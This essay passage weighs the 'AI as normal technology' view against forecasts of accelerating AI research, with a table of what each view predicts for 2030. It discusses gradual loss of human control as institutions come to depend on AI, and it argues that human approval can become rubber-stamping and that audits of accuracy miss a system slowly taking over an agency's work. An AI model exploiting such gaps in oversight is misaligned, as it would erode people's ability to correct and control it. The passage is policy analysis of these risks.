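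Dependence on AI can form quickly. The Pentagon took two months longer than planned to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems, and it remained dependent on AI because it switched to other companies' models.

Human review may not prevent this. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself says that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either the person ends up approving decisions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. It relies instead on audits, monitoring, and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong. These can catch errors, but an accurate system that slowly takes over an agency's work would pass every audit of its accuracy.

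Credit scoring is the closest thing to a test case. Lenders automated most consumer decisions, profited from it, and reduced the discretion of loan officers. Yet people still choose the cut-offs, legislatures have limited which facts a score can use, and the EU's highest court extended applicants' rights in 2023. Half a century of successful automation did not put lending beyond human control. But the legislatures, courts and regulators that oversaw lending still relied on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which those institutions depend on AI too.

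*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this scenario for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about inequality, concentrated power and eroded trust. They think that these risks matter more than a sudden takeover if AI is a normal technology, but that they are unlikely to be existential.

Slow adoption helps most against this risk, because the risk depends on many institutions handing over work to AI and keeps growing as they do. The delay is also hardest to defend politically for this risk, because each cautious institution gives up a real benefit for a safeguard that works only if others are cautious too.

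### What each side would expect by 2030

Neither side focuses on 2030, so this table applies their arguments to that year. The right-hand column describes what would follow if Cotra's extrapolation held.

| Evidence in 2030 | If AI is a normal technology | If AI research keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Agents do most well-defined tasks, and people choose the questions and judge the results | Agents do nearly all of it, and have for two years or more |
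| Open-ended work | Experts still find agents' papers weaker than those of good researchers | Experts prefer the agents' papers |
| Forecasting elections | Trained teams of people do about as well as AI | AI does clearly better |
| Decisions about individuals | Depth of use rises slowly in courts and hiring | Institutions hand over whole classes of decisions, or events overtake them |
| Serious failures | Regulators usually respond before a faulty system spreads | Faulty systems often spread first |

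The forecasting row comes from the 2025 essay's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. This is a fair test because the outcomes are public and nobody can redact them.

The faster view can be tested sooner than the normal-technology view, which predicts change over decades and so is hard to refute in four years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If people are still choosing the experiments after these dates, the case for rapid self-improvement will be much weaker.

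An increase in the number of institutions that have AI would fit either view, because a court can own a system that its judges ignore. The share of decisions in which AI is used would be more informative, particularly where errors do serious harm. If that share rose from a few percent to half in several fields at once, in peacetime, it would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI takes decades to spread.

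Each side could also be right about its own subject. Agents might run most AI research by 2030 while judges, recruiters and caseworkers decide much as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have been right about slow adoption, but the risks from misuse and automated research would have arrived anyway.
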